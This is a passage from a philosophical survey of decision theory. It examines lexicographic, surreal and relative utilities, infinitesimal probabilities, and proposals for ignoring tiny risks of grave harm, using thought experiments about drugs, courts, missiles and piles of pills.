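Engineers often use a different method, the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises reward subject to a limit on risk. Suppose the limit is 1%, a safe route has no risk and no reward, and a dangerous route has a 2% risk and a reward of 10. The best permitted policy is to choose between the routes by tossing a coin, which gives a 1% risk and an expected reward of 5. The lexicographic agent takes the safe route. In a constrained process, the best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava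 and colleagues attribute both differences to constrained processes violating independence as well as continuity. A limit of zero would make the constrained agent take the safe route too, but if every route carried some risk, no policy would meet that limit. The lexicographic agent would still take the route with the least risk.

Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only problems in which the goals cannot be traded off, and that such problems may be uncommon. They propose no new algorithms and say that lexicographic optimisation remains difficult. When a designer knows the environment and it does not change, a simpler, single-number reward may be enough.

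## Infinitesimal, surreal and relative utilities

Lexicographic vectors record deaths and headaches separately, so a headache still counts when there is also a death. We can also give each outcome a single utility from a larger number system that includes infinite numbers. Positive infinite numbers in these systems increase when we add 1 and decrease when we halve them, whereas the symbol ∞ stays the same in both cases.

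### Infinite numbers with ordinary arithmetic

Suppose we add to the real numbers a new number ω (omega), larger than every one of them, and require the usual rules of algebra to hold for it. Then (ω + 1) − ω = 1, which is positive, so ω + 1 is greater than ω. Likewise, 0.2ω − 0.01ω = 0.19ω, so a fifth of ω is greater than a hundredth of it. Also, ω − ω = 0. The earlier proof that ∞ + (−∞) has no finite value doesn't apply to ω, because it relied on 1 + ∞ = ∞, and 1 + ω is not equal to ω. Since we can divide by ω, there is also a number 1/ω, which is greater than 0 and smaller than every positive real number. Mathematicians call such a number an infinitesimal.

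Decision theorists use two systems of this kind. Abraham Robinson's hyperreal numbers, also called nonstandard numbers, are infinite sequences of real numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … stands for 5, and 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number because its terms eventually exceed any constant. Adding 1 to it gives 2, 3, 4, …, which is larger at every place. The sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … alternate in which is larger, and a device called an ultrafilter determines which counts as the larger number.

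John Conway's surreal numbers are built up from the empty set. Each number has a set of smaller numbers on its left and a set of larger ones on its right, and it is the simplest number that fits between them. Two empty sets give 0. Putting 0 on the left and nothing on the right gives 1, and putting 0 on the left and 1 on the right gives 1/2. Once we have all the whole numbers, putting them on the left and nothing on the right gives ω. Keeping them on the left and putting ω on the right gives ω − 1.

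### Surreal expected utility

Suppose a death has a utility of −ω, a headache −1 and a full recovery 0. The doctor's three drugs then have expected utilities of −0.2ω, −0.01ω and −0.00000001ω, and letting the patient die has a utility of −ω. All four values differ, and the safest drug has the highest.

If a death has a utility of −ω and a headache has a utility of −1, deaths keep their priority over headaches. For any real probability *p* above zero and any finite number *n* of headaches, ω is greater than *n*/*p*, so *p*ω is greater than *n*. A chance *p* of one death is therefore worse than *n* headaches. Headaches still count when two outcomes have the same number of deaths. A death with a billion headaches has a utility of −ω − 1,000,000,000, which is lower than the −ω of a death alone.

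Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, build a general theory of choice on the surreal numbers. They begin with three coin tosses that each yield an infinite good on heads. On tails, the first yields 0, the second 10,000 and the third −10,000. If heads is worth ∞, all three have the same expected utility, although the second is at least as good as the others however the coin lands. If heads is worth ω, their expected utilities are 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the second is best. The theory also ranks gambles between infinite bliss and infinite torment, whose expected utility is undefined when the outcomes are valued at ∞ and −∞. A fair coin gives 0.5ω − 0.5ω = 0, and a coin that lands on bliss nine times in ten gives 0.8ω.

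They then prove a surreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. It can keep continuity, the axiom that lexical views reject, because it allows probabilities to be surreal too. The axiom requires only that some chance of the worse outcome be exactly as bad as the milder one, and this chance can be infinitesimal. If death has utility −ω and a headache has utility −1, no ordinary chance of death is exactly as bad as a headache, but a chance of 1/ω is, since 1/ω × −ω = −1.

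Chen and Rubio acknowledge in a note that allowing infinitesimal probabilities creates a problem. They imagine Theresa, who gives probability 0.6 to Odin being the true god and 0.4 to Ra. Each would reward his followers with an afterlife worth ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no sum of money could persuade her to follow Ra. But if her two probabilities differed by only 1/ω, following Odin would be better by a single unit, and a small bribe would be enough. The theory cannot represent someone who would still refuse every bribe in that case. They reply that finite utilities do no better.

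### Relative utilities

In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Paul Bartha avoids new numbers by working with ratios. If utilities are finite, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base point Z that ranks no higher than either, is

*U*(A, B; Z) = (*u*(A) − *u*(Z)) / (*u*(B) − *u*(Z)).

In the traveller's case, the utility of Bangkok relative to Cardiff, measured from Amsterdam, is 3/4 whichever scale we use.

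The ratio also has a meaning when no finite utilities exist, because Bartha defines it using only preferences among gambles with real-number probabilities. Suppose A is worse than B. We offer the agent a gamble that gives B with some probability and Z otherwise, and raise the probability from 0 to 1. The utility of A relative to B is the probability at which the gamble changes from worse than A to better. If A is better than B, we swap them and take the reciprocal, counting 1/0 as ∞. So salvation has infinite utility relative to an ordinary life if any nonzero chance of salvation is better than getting that life for certain.

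We can apply it to the drugs by measuring everything relative to a full recovery, with death as the base point, so recovery scores 1 and death scores 0. A gamble's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. The drugs therefore score 0.8, 0.99 and 0.99999999, and the doctor should give the safest.

Recovery with a headache, however, also scores 1. It is better than every gamble with a risk of death, so the switch comes only when the probability of a full recovery reaches 1. Two drugs that each kill 1% of patients therefore both score 0.99, even if one gives all the survivors a headache, which is a harmful tie. For Bartha, an option must have a top score from a given base point to be best, but a top score is not sufficient.

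Changing the base point breaks the tie. Suppose a third drug, Z, also kills 1% and gives the survivors two headaches. With Z as the base point, the drug with one headache has a utility of 1/2 relative to the drug with none, so the drug with none is better. Pascal's wager needs a similar adjustment. Relative to salvation, every earthly outcome has a utility of 0, and Jordan Howard Sobel had objected that such a bounded scale loses the differences among earthly goods. Bartha recovers them by measuring earthly outcomes relative to one another. The full set of ratios therefore includes the information about headaches, but an agent who used only one base point could still impose headaches without counting them.

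Oppy (2021), in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, objects that the framework assumes nobody has infinitesimal credences, and argues that we cannot accept this assumption if such credences are at least as legitimate as infinite utilities. The objection is fair against a Pascalian who believes in infinite amounts of value, but it has less force against a doctor who uses infinite ratios only as shorthand for her preferences among ordinary gambles.

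### How large is ω?

The facts about deaths and headaches don't determine whether a death should have a utility of −ω, −2ω or −ω². Hájek and Bartha both find it arbitrary to cap human utility at one infinite number when there are larger ones. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, replies that utility scales always involve arbitrary choices, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the unit and the zero point open. Chen and Rubio add that scoring an apple 1 and salvation ω represents the same preferences as scoring them ω and ω².

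This is right about units, but lowering a death from −ω to −ω² while leaving a headache at −1 also changes the ratio between the two harms. If all probabilities are real numbers and death is the only harm on its level, both scales still rank every option alike. But if infinitesimal probabilities are possible, a 1/ω chance of death is as bad as one headache on the first scale and ω headaches on the second.

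To give ω a definite size, an agent therefore needs preferences about infinitesimal chances, and Herzberg accepts that his theorem requires her to compare lotteries with arbitrary hyperreal chances. People probably don't have such detailed preferences. Chen and Rubio try to make them intelligible with a lottery that has one ticket for every whole number, each equally likely to win. Rene would take a free ticket for a $10 prize but would not pay any amount for it. She values the ticket at more than nothing but less than any sum of money, so she must think her chance of winning is infinitesimal. This explains what it means to have an infinitesimal credence, but her choices about money would be the same whether her credence were 1/ω, 2/ω or 1/ω².

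### Can anything exceed salvation?

Hájek's objection that a repaired wager lets something be better than salvation is especially strong when salvation has utility ω. The value ω + 1 is greater, and ω² is as many times larger than ω as ω is than 1. The same is true of ω³ relative to ω², and so on, so salvation is negligible compared with infinitely many larger values.

Chen and Rubio reply that a number in the system need not be the value of any outcome. Salvation is surpassed only if some possible outcome is better, and if one is, it is better whatever numbers we use. This reply works for ω², since it is hard to name anything infinitely better than salvation. It works less well for ω + 1, which could be the value of salvation and an apple, and they doubt that it is rational to be indifferent to the apple. Herzberg gives a more serious example, in which a saved person would be even better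 off if the people she loves were saved too.

Herzberg also constructs a number system of the kind Hájek thought impossible. Its greatest value stays the same when any finite number is added to it and falls when multiplied by a probability below 1. His representation theorem for this system makes strong assumptions, including that the agent is indifferent among all outcomes other than salvation. Relative utilities have the same two properties without requiring this indifference. Measured from an earthly base point, salvation gets the same score with or without an apple, and a 50% chance of salvation gets half that score.

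### Comparison with vectors

A surreal utility of −*a*ω − *b*, where *a* and *b* are real numbers, corresponds to the vector (−*a*, −*b*). We compare two such utilities lexicographically, first by their multiples of ω and then, only if those are equal, by their remainders. With real probabilities and finitely many tiers, surreal utilities and vectors rank all options the same way. They also have the same problem with tiny risks. In the festival example, an extra ten-billionth of an expected death still outweighs ten thousand headaches.

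The surreal and vector rankings differ once probabilities can be infinitesimal. In the surreal theory, a 1/ω chance of death ties with a headache. As a vector, that chance is (−1/ω, 0), which is worse than the headache's (0, −1). Vectors can therefore represent the absolute refusal that Chen and Rubio's theory cannot. Someone who thinks a small enough chance of death could be no worse than a headache needs the surreal numbers.

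The number system also makes it easy to add tiers. If we discover a harm that is worse than any number of headaches but less bad than any real chance of death, we can score it −√ω and leave the other utilities unchanged. If utilities were vectors, we would have to insert an entry into every outcome's vector.

Infinitesimals can represent leximin for a fixed number of people, which no real-valued function can do when welfare varies continuously. For three people, we take the lowest level, add the second lowest divided by ω, and add the highest divided by ω². Then (1, 10, 10) scores 1 + 10/ω + 10/ω², which is more than the 1 + 2/ω + 2/ω² for (1, 2, 2). If Ana opens the sluice gate, the score falls by slightly more than 8/ω.

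Chen and Rubio restrict their theory to finitely many states and leave infinite sums to later work, so their theorem does not cover adding up the welfare of infinitely many people.

### When negligible differences count as none

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* uses hyperreal utilities for nearly the opposite purpose, to let side issues drop out of a decision when something far more important is at stake. It does this by counting a positive number *x* as "qualitatively larger" than a smaller positive number *y* only if (*x* − *y*)/*x* is not infinitesimal. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between them.

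For example, suppose two lotteries give you the same chance *p* of a holiday in Hawaii. If you don't win the holiday, the first gives you nothing and the second gives you your favourite magazine. Let the holiday be worth 1, the magazine an infinitesimal ε, and nothing 0. The lotteries are then worth *p* and *p* + (1 − *p*)ε. The difference is infinitesimal in proportion to *p*, so they count as equally good. But when no holiday is at stake, you prefer the magazine to nothing, because the difference in proportion to the magazine's value is (ε − 0)/ε = 1, which is not infinitesimal.

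The tie violates independence, since mixing the holiday into both options removes your preference for the magazine. Continuity fails too, because any real chance of the holiday is better than any finite number of magazines. Lexicographic expected utility violates only continuity. Lehmann shows that a lexicographic ordering that satisfies his postulates must satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so the two theories barely overlap.

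Lehmann's rule brings back harmful equal-value classes. Applied to the leximin scores above, it makes (1, 10, 10) and (1, 2, 2) equally good, because 8/ω is infinitesimal relative to 1. As long as the lowest level is above zero, the rule turns leximin back into maximin. Lehmann himself derives a form of maximin for lotteries, in which the agent looks at the worst possible outcome and then at its probability. Two lotteries that match on both are tied, whatever their other outcomes.

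In the doctor's case, the ranking depends on which outcome we set to 0. If we apply the rule to harms, with recovery at 0, a headache at −1 and a death at −ω, the doctor should avoid causing headaches when neither drug can kill. If both drugs carry a 1% risk of death, a headache for every survivor makes no difference. If we instead set death at 0, recovery at ω and recovery with a headache at ω − 1, the last two tie even when the patient is certain to survive. Lehmann notes that adding a constant to every utility can change the ranking, and that real people also treat gains and losses differently. This dependence on the zero point may help the theory describe behaviour, but it is undesirable in an account of which outcomes are better.

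He claims only that such indifference need not be irrational. Somebody buying a lottery ticket may be thinking about Hawaii and not care about the magazine. This is plausible when the buyer is the only person affected. But losing the first lottery might leave somebody else with a headache that they would not have if the buyer lost the second. The buyer's focus on the main prize would hardly show that the headache did no harm.

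### Infinitesimal probabilities

In all the examples of infinite or infinitesimal utility, one outcome can be far more important than another without being unlikely. Infinitesimal probabilities concern how likely an event is, and the outcomes may have ordinary finite values. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, illustrates these probabilities with a die that could come to rest on one of its twelve edges. You would not prefer a bet on six or any edge to a bet on six alone. But you would rather bet on all the edges than on one of them, so you don't treat landing on an edge as impossible.

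Game theorists need something similar because a player may have to plan for a move that she thinks has probability zero. In 1991, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel proposed lexicographic probability systems for this purpose. An agent has a list of probability measures, calculates expected utilities with the first, and uses the second only to break ties. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) gives an example with two states. The first measure assigns each state a probability of 1/2, and the second assigns all the probability to state 1. The agent prefers a $1 bet on state 1 to a $1 bet on state 2, but would switch if the bet on state 2 paid $1.01.

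Such a list works like a single probability equal to the first measure plus an infinitesimal ε times the second. Halpern proves that when there are finitely many states, the two approaches support the same rankings of bets with real-valued payoffs. With infinitely many states, nonstandard probabilities are more general. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, nevertheless find a lexicographic representation for one family of them. Like the hyperreals, the probabilities in this family depend on the choice of an ultrafilter. Brickhill and Horsten also mention the objection that infinitesimal differences give more detail than our intuitions justify.

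A lexicographic probability system can reverse the priority that lexicographic utility gives to deaths. Suppose a death has a finite utility of −100, and a doctor compares drugs by expected utility under one probability measure, using a second measure only to break ties. One drug has a fatal side effect with probability 0 under the first measure and 0.3 under the second. Another drug is certain not to kill. If the drugs are otherwise alike, they tie under the first measure, and the second favours the safe drug. But if the safe drug is also certain to cause a headache, it has lower expected utility under the first measure, so the doctor gives the drug that could kill.

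If we multiply an infinite disutility by an infinitesimal probability, the result depends on their sizes. If a death has utility −ω, a 1/ω chance of death is as bad as one headache, and a 1/ω² chance is less bad than any real fraction of a headache. A surreal theory can therefore treat some dangers as too improbable to matter. But evidence about drugs or road traffic supports probabilities such as one in a trillion. These are real numbers, so multiplying any of them by ω still gives an infinite disutility.

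## Small risks of the gravest harm

Suppose a friend has a headache, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. In Smith's version of the case, the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing somebody. If a death has a utility of (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), the drive has an expected utility of (−0.00000001, 0), which ranks below the headache. The lexical ranking therefore implies that you must let your friend suffer, and the same would be true if a million friends had headaches.

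Many people who think that no number of headaches is as bad as a death would still make the drive. But under vector utilities, any chance of the graver harm, however small, outweighs everything on the lower tiers. This conflict is the *problem of risk*, which vector utilities leave unsolved.

### Zero tolerance, certainty or a threshold

Consider an act that would do a great deal of lesser good but has a probability *p* of going against the weightier reason. Huemer argues that a lexical theorist can respond in three ways:

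- Zero tolerance: refuse whenever *p* is above 0.
- Certainty only: refuse when *p* is 1, and otherwise accept if the lesser good is large enough.
- A threshold: refuse when *p* is above some level between 0 and 1, and below that level accept if the lesser good is large enough.

Zero tolerance would close the criminal courts, because every conviction carries some chance of punishing an innocent person. Shelly Kagan, whom Barrington quotes, describes an agent so afraid of killing someone that she huddles in a corner and tries not to breathe too loudly. Zero tolerance would also distort charity for anyone who, like Parfit, gives great art priority over any quantity of lesser goods. Almost anybody might produce a masterpiece if trained and paid to try, so the search for such people could absorb every donation in the world and leave nothing for people whose lives are barely worth living.

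Giving the weightier reason priority only when it certainly applies avoids these absurd results. But the priority would then never affect a real choice, because nobody is ever completely certain that a defendant is innocent or that a grant will lead to a masterpiece.

Zero tolerance would be easier to follow if most acts had no chance of breaking the rule. An absolutist could try to achieve this by prohibiting only intentional harm to innocent people. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but he may know that he does not intend to kill them. Huemer doubts that anyone can be certain even of this, since people may have unconscious intentions. The larger difficulty is that someone can intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. A soldier who aims at a man with a 1% chance of being a civilian still needs to know how large a chance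 is acceptable.

### When permissible acts add up

A threshold seems the most sensible of the three answers. In an example on Huemer's blog, Fake Nous, a court may punish a defendant only if the chance that the defendant is innocent is at most 5%. Two defendants each have a 4% chance of being innocent, so the court may convict either one. But if it convicts both, the chance that it has punished at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above the threshold.

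The example conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is permissible to do A whether or not you do B, and permissible to do B whether or not you do A, then it is permissible to do both. The "whether or not" clauses exclude cases in which one act changes the effects of the other. For example, cutting either of two wires alone might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The two convictions do not interact in this way.

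Thresholds cause the opposite problem when the weightier reason is a reason to do something. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away. You could give it all to poor people, who would benefit in proportion to the amount, or you could support one or two struggling artists, who need $10,000 each to continue working. Assume the poor people are not suffering greatly, since Parfit leaves open whether relieving great suffering matters as much as the best things in life. Let the threshold be 10%, and let each artist have a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece if you support them. The chance for each artist is below the threshold, so each $10,000 should go to the poor, whether or not you support the other artist. But supporting both artists gives about a 17% chance of at least one masterpiece, which is above the threshold, so the whole $20,000 should go to the artists.

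A defender could apply the threshold to sequences of acts and not just single acts. The court could then convict either defendant, but not both. This is tolerable for two trials but not for a legal system. Suppose a very cautious court convicts only when the chance of innocence is 0.005%, a thousandth of the threshold. The combined risk passes 5% at the 1,026th conviction, and after that the court has to acquit everyone.

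We would also have to decide whose acts belong to the sequence. If a jury has to count the convictions by all other juries, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the courts hear more cases. If it counts only its own, a new jury can convict at 95% certainty, while one that has already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent needs about 99%. A defendant's fate should not depend on which other trials his jurors have sat through.

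One reader of Fake Nous replies that we should distinguish punishing someone we know is innocent from knowing that at least one person we have punished is innocent. A sensible person knows that at least one of her beliefs is false, but she holds no particular belief that she knows is false. Similarly, a court can know that some of the people it convicts are innocent without ever convicting anyone it knows is innocent. This reply requires us to look at the risk to each defendant separately.

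### A separate limit for each person

*Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends absolutism against an earlier version of the risk argument by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. On its individualist view, risks to different people do not add up to a single risk that somebody must answer for. An absolutist can therefore limit the risk to each person and ignore the chance that at least one person will suffer. The court may then convict both defendants, because neither has more than a 4% chance of being wrongly punished. A legal system can also be permissible even though it is almost certain to punish some innocent people every year.

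Huemer grants that this is progress, since the conflict with Two Rights remains only when several acts endanger the same person, which happens less often. But he thinks such limits give badly wrong answers when we compare acts that endanger different numbers of people. Suppose Joe is a soldier in a just war and can choose among three tactics, each of which would end the war and save many times more lives than it took. Killing enemy combatants violates nobody's rights, and the limit on the risk of violating any one person's rights is 10%.

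| Tactic | Highest risk to any one person's rights | Expected innocent deaths | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are all non-combatants (10%) or all combatants (90%) | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Let a computer pick one of ten cities, each with a million non-combatants, and destroy it | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

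If Joe can only choose between the shooting and the missile, he has to launch the missile. It will certainly kill a million innocent people, but since the computer picks the city at random, no person's risk of being killed exceeds 10%. Changing the limit does not help, because we could change the number of cities to match.

The individualist could add that, among the tactics within the limit, Joe should choose the one with the fewest expected deaths. Joe would then bomb the building instead of the city when both are available, but he would still have to choose either one over shooting the brother. The limit gives complete priority to a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in one man's risk, and the number of people at risk matters only when choosing among tactics within the limit.

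### Leaving small risks out of the decision

Another group of replies uses the threshold to decide which possibilities an agent considers at all. Hawley, whose defence of absolutism also appeared in 2008, proposed a fixed probability below which an agent disregards the chance of wrongdoing. Risk analysts call a risk small enough to disregard a *de minimis* risk. Lee-Stronach, who published his solution as the article *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), combined this idea with vector utilities, and Smith has developed it further. Smith's rule has three steps:

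1. List the possible outcomes of each act and cross out those with a probability below the threshold.
2. Divide the probability of each remaining outcome by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again.
3. Use the new probabilities to calculate an expected vector for each act, and compare the vectors tier by tier.

Suppose we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 50 million. A fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy has half that probability, so we ignore it. The drive is then treated as certain to go well and has the vector (0, 0), which is better than the headache's (0, −1). A certain death still ranks below any number of headaches, because the rule only removes unlikely outcomes.

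Smith and Lee-Stronach disagree about whether agents must ignore small risks. Smith claims only that they may. You may drive to the pharmacy, and perhaps you may also stay at home because of the risk. Lee-Stronach thinks people have a duty to ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, because doing so helps them comply with morality. An official who investigated every dubious conspiracy theory would make slower and worse decisions about public safety. The right threshold is the one that would have the best expected results as the official's policy, given the stakes, the quality of her information and the time available, so it can vary from one decision to the next.

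This justification does not obviously cover the drive to the pharmacy. Policies, like acts, have to satisfy the first tier before the second tier counts, so a rule of ignoring small risks of death is justified only if it saves lives or at least does not increase deaths. The rule may meet that condition for an official with a hundred reports to read, but someone deciding whether to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache has nothing to investigate. A policy of never driving to relieve headaches would be easy to follow, and it would prevent some deaths. Smith gives a different reason for ignoring such risks. He thinks that if you treat a tiny risk of death as a live possibility, you turn an errand into a matter of life and death and lose sight of the value of relieving the headache. On his view, even an ideal agent with unlimited time could have reason to ignore such risks.

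In Lee-Stronach's speed-limit case, applying the rule means ignoring a small chance of disaster, and this changes which policy looks safer. If the official raises the limit for self-driving vehicles, there is a 0.1% chance that pedestrians will be careless, with a value of −1,000 on the safety tier. If she keeps the present limit, there is a 45% chance of carelessness, with a value of −2. The expected values on this first tier are −1 and −0.9, so ordinary lexicographic utility favours the present limit. Lee-Stronach has her ignore the 0.1% chance and raise the limit, which satisfies passengers. If the values stand for deaths, his recommendation has the higher expected number of deaths.

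Smith and Lee-Stronach also apply the threshold at different stages. Lee-Stronach removes improbable outcomes before setting up the decision problem, whereas Smith keeps them in the model but has the decision rule ignore them. The difference matters when we get new evidence. Suppose an act has three possible outcomes with probabilities of 99%, 0.99% and 0.01%, and the threshold is 0.1%, so we ignore the least likely outcome. If we then learn that the most likely outcome will not happen, the probability of the ignored outcome rises to 1%, and we ought to consider it. We can do so only if it is still in the model, as it is in Smith's.

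### The pile of pills

Thresholds on outcomes have a problem that thresholds on acts do not, because we can describe the same outcomes in more or less detail. In Smith's example, you could give your friend a pill picked at random from a pile of 100 million indistinguishable pills, all painkillers except one, which is deadly poison. The chance of handing over the poison is 0.00000001, below the threshold of 0.00000002, so you may ignore it and hand over a pill.

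Now let the pile contain ten poisoned pills. The chance of poisoning your friend is 0.0000001, five times the threshold, so it seems that you must let the headache run its course. But we could also say that there are ten ways to poison your friend, one for each pill. Each has a probability of 0.00000001, and you may ignore all ten. The verdict depends on how we describe the outcomes:

| Description of the outcomes | What the rule ignores | Value of handing over a pill | Verdict |
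|---|---|---|---|
| Your friend gets poison, or a painkiller | nothing | (−0.0000001, 0) | Don't |
| One outcome for each poisoned pill, and one for all the painkillers | all ten poisonings | (0, 0) | You may |
| One outcome for every pill | everything | undefined | None |

Ordinary expected utility gives the same result on all three descriptions, because the ten small probabilities add up to the large one.

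One remedy would be to count outcomes as different only if they differ in value. All ten poisonings are equally bad, so under this rule they count as one outcome, and you must not hand over a pill. But suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. These outcomes differ in value, so they count separately. Each then falls below the threshold, and the rule now allows you to hand over a pill, even though the expected number of deaths is 5.5 times as high as before.

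Barrington makes the same point with two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile and may ignore risks below 0.3%. Boris's missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing 100 civilians. Doris's has the same chance of going astray, but it would be equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians or one with 101. Boris has to cancel his test, but Doris may go ahead because she has two separate risks of 0.2%, both below the threshold.

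Another remedy is to describe outcomes as finely as possible so that the model leaves out less information, but this can put every outcome below the threshold. We would have to distinguish the painkillers as well as the poisons, giving 100 million outcomes with a probability of 0.00000001 each. Crossing them all out leaves no probability, so renormalising would mean dividing by zero. The same problem arises beyond the pile if we can always split a possibility into less probable ones, because every act then has a description on which all its outcomes fall below any threshold we choose. For example, we could divide the safe drives to the pharmacy by the exact time of arrival.

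We might lower the threshold as we describe the outcomes in more detail. Barrington answers with a third commander, whose missile has slightly less than a 0.3% chance of going astray, so he is allowed to test it. Somebody then offers him a lottery with 1,000 different prizes if the test succeeds. Each successful outcome now has a probability of just under 0.1%, so we have to lower the threshold below that to take any of them into account. But then the risk of the missile going astray is above the threshold, so the offer of a prize makes the test forbidden.

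### Comparing outcomes by their odds

Lee-Stronach anticipated the risk of ignoring every outcome, so he compares each one with the most probable outcome of the same act and ignores it only if it is sufficiently less likely. With odds of 1 to 99, the official ignores an outcome if the most probable one is more than 99 times as likely. The most probable outcome is never ignored, so the value of an act is always defined. If the outcomes in the pile of pills are described as finely as possible, all 100 million are equally likely and none can be ignored. You then have to count all ten poisonings and must not hand over a pill.

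The odds still depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose an act has a 99.8% chance of being safe and a 0.2% chance of violating a duty, and we ignore outcomes less than 0.003 times as likely as the most probable one. The violation is about 0.002 times as likely as safety, so we ignore it. Barrington points out we can split the safe outcome into two equal halves, perhaps according to how a coin lands in another room. The violation is now about 0.004 times as likely as either half, so we can no longer ignore it, and the act becomes impermissible.

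Smith proves more generally that if possibilities divide without limit, we can take any outcome with a positive probability and split all the others so finely that we ignore them. For example, we can treat the ten poisonings in the pile as one outcome with a probability of 0.0000001, and use 0.00000002 as the threshold for the odds. We can then split the safe outcome into a quadrillion equally likely parts, which differ in details such as the weather. Each part is only about a hundred-millionth as likely as the poisoning, which is below the threshold, so we ignore them all. Handing over a pill now has the vector (−1, 0), as if it were certain to kill. Splitting the poisoning too could make the same act look safe again.

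Lee-Stronach thinks that a moral theory has to settle how outcomes are described by specifying which risks matter. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance that pedestrians are careless only on weekdays and a 0.8% chance that they are careless only at weekends. Each chance is below odds of 1 to 99, but the combined 1.6% chance that pedestrians are careless at some time is above them. If different groups are at risk on different days, perhaps children at weekends, the official may have reasons of fairness to consider the two possibilities separately. For a danger that everyone shares, such as a nuclear accident, only the combined risk may matter. This is a reasonable way to choose between two descriptions, but it does not explain why the acceptability of a risk should depend on how finely we describe the outcomes in which nothing goes wrong.

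### Risk as abnormality

Smith attributes the instability to the fact that probability can be divided into smaller and smaller portions. In his example, someone spends an hour without protection in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of catching a disease. Her average chance of catching it in any particular second is about one in 4,500. If she may ignore a risk of that size, she may ignore it for each of the 3,600 seconds, and so for the whole hour.

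He proposes judging which outcomes we may ignore by how abnormal they are. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car kills somebody on a short trip, we want to know whether the brakes failed, the driver lost consciousness, or something else went wrong. But if you pick a pill at random from a pile with some poison in it and get a poisoned one, there is nothing further to explain. The same is true if the visitor to the ward catches the disease in the seventeenth second. Describing an outcome more narrowly makes it less probable but not more abnormal.

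Smith gives each proposition a degree of abnormality, which is a whole number from 0 upwards or infinity. The degrees satisfy three axioms:

- A proposition true in every possible case has degree 0.
- A proposition true in no possible case has an infinite degree.
- The degree of "X or Y" is the lower of the degrees of X and Y, since explaining either one is enough to explain why "X or Y" is true.

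The abnormality of an outcome given an act is the degree of the act and outcome together minus the degree of the act alone. We ignore outcomes whose abnormality given the act is above a chosen threshold, renormalise the probabilities of the rest, and compare expected vectors as before. We now use probability only to weight the remaining outcomes, not to decide which ones to ignore.

This rule never ignores every outcome. One of the possible outcomes of an act is bound to happen, so "one of these outcomes occurs" adds no abnormality to the act and has degree 0. By the third axiom, at least one of the outcomes must then also have degree 0, which is never above the threshold. In the pile of pills, no pill would need more explanation than another, so all the outcomes have degree 0. The rule therefore ignores none of them, and it forbids handing over a pill.

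Finer descriptions can still change the verdict, but only up to a point. The outcome "somebody gets hurt on the drive" might have a low degree of abnormality because people often catch a finger in a car door. If we separate the fatal crashes from the pinched fingers, we may be able to ignore the crashes. But once all the possibilities within each outcome have the same degree of abnormality, dividing the outcomes further makes no difference. Smith proves that every decision problem has such a description, so an agent who describes outcomes as finely as possible reaches a stable verdict.

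Lexical theorists can also use the proposal to answer a familiar defence of continuity. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, and defenders of continuity answer that these people would cross the street to pick up a $10 bill. Smith replies that a fatal accident while crossing a quiet street would need an explanation, whereas losing a lottery with your life at stake would not.

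### The limits of abnormality

If abnormality determines which risks we may ignore, we can reach opposite verdicts on equally probable risks. Smith's rule forbids you to hand over a pill even if only one in a billion is poisoned, but it allows the drive, which is ten times as likely to kill. If you have to choose between these two ways of relieving the headache, the rule favours the drive. Your friend and the other people on the road might prefer the pill because it is less likely to kill anyone, even though a death from the drive would be easier to explain.

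Smith acknowledges a more serious difficulty. An outcome can be highly abnormal and still probable, and his rule would then permit an agent to ignore it. For example, a company might plan a billion separate deliveries of painkillers, each with a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody. Under the third axiom, a list of alternatives is as abnormal as its least abnormal member, so if a fatal accident on any one delivery is abnormal enough to ignore, so is a fatal accident on at least one of the billion. Yet the chance of at least one death is about 99.995%. Smith's axioms imply that the normal result is that nobody dies, but most of us would say that this is the result that needs explaining.

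The same feature gives the rule an advantage over probability thresholds. Permissible acts remain permissible when combined, as long as one act does not make the bad results of another less abnormal. The court can convict both defendants, and any number of others, if each wrongful conviction would be abnormal enough. The rule therefore satisfies Two Rights in these cases, but only because it lets the agent ignore a harm that will almost certainly happen to somebody.

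To soften the result, Smith suggests using a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. He also points out that his rule only permits us to ignore an outcome and never requires us to. But if the threshold is stricter for the company's plan than for a single delivery, each delivery is permissible and the plan as a whole is not, which is Huemer's problem again. And people would object to the permission itself, since it lets us ignore a near-certain death. Smith calls the possibility troubling and leaves a full treatment for later work.

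### Discounting creates new ties

Lexicographic vectors distinguish two risks however small the difference between them, and discounting small risks gives up this advantage. In a case from Barrington, you are about to vaccinate a patient and may ignore risks below one in 500,000. The ordinary vaccine has a one-in-100-million chance of being defective and killing her. While waiting, you mix a chemical into one dose, which turns it bright pink and raises its risk of killing her a hundredfold, to one in a million. That is still below the threshold. If you ignore both risks, the two doses have the same value, so you may inject either.

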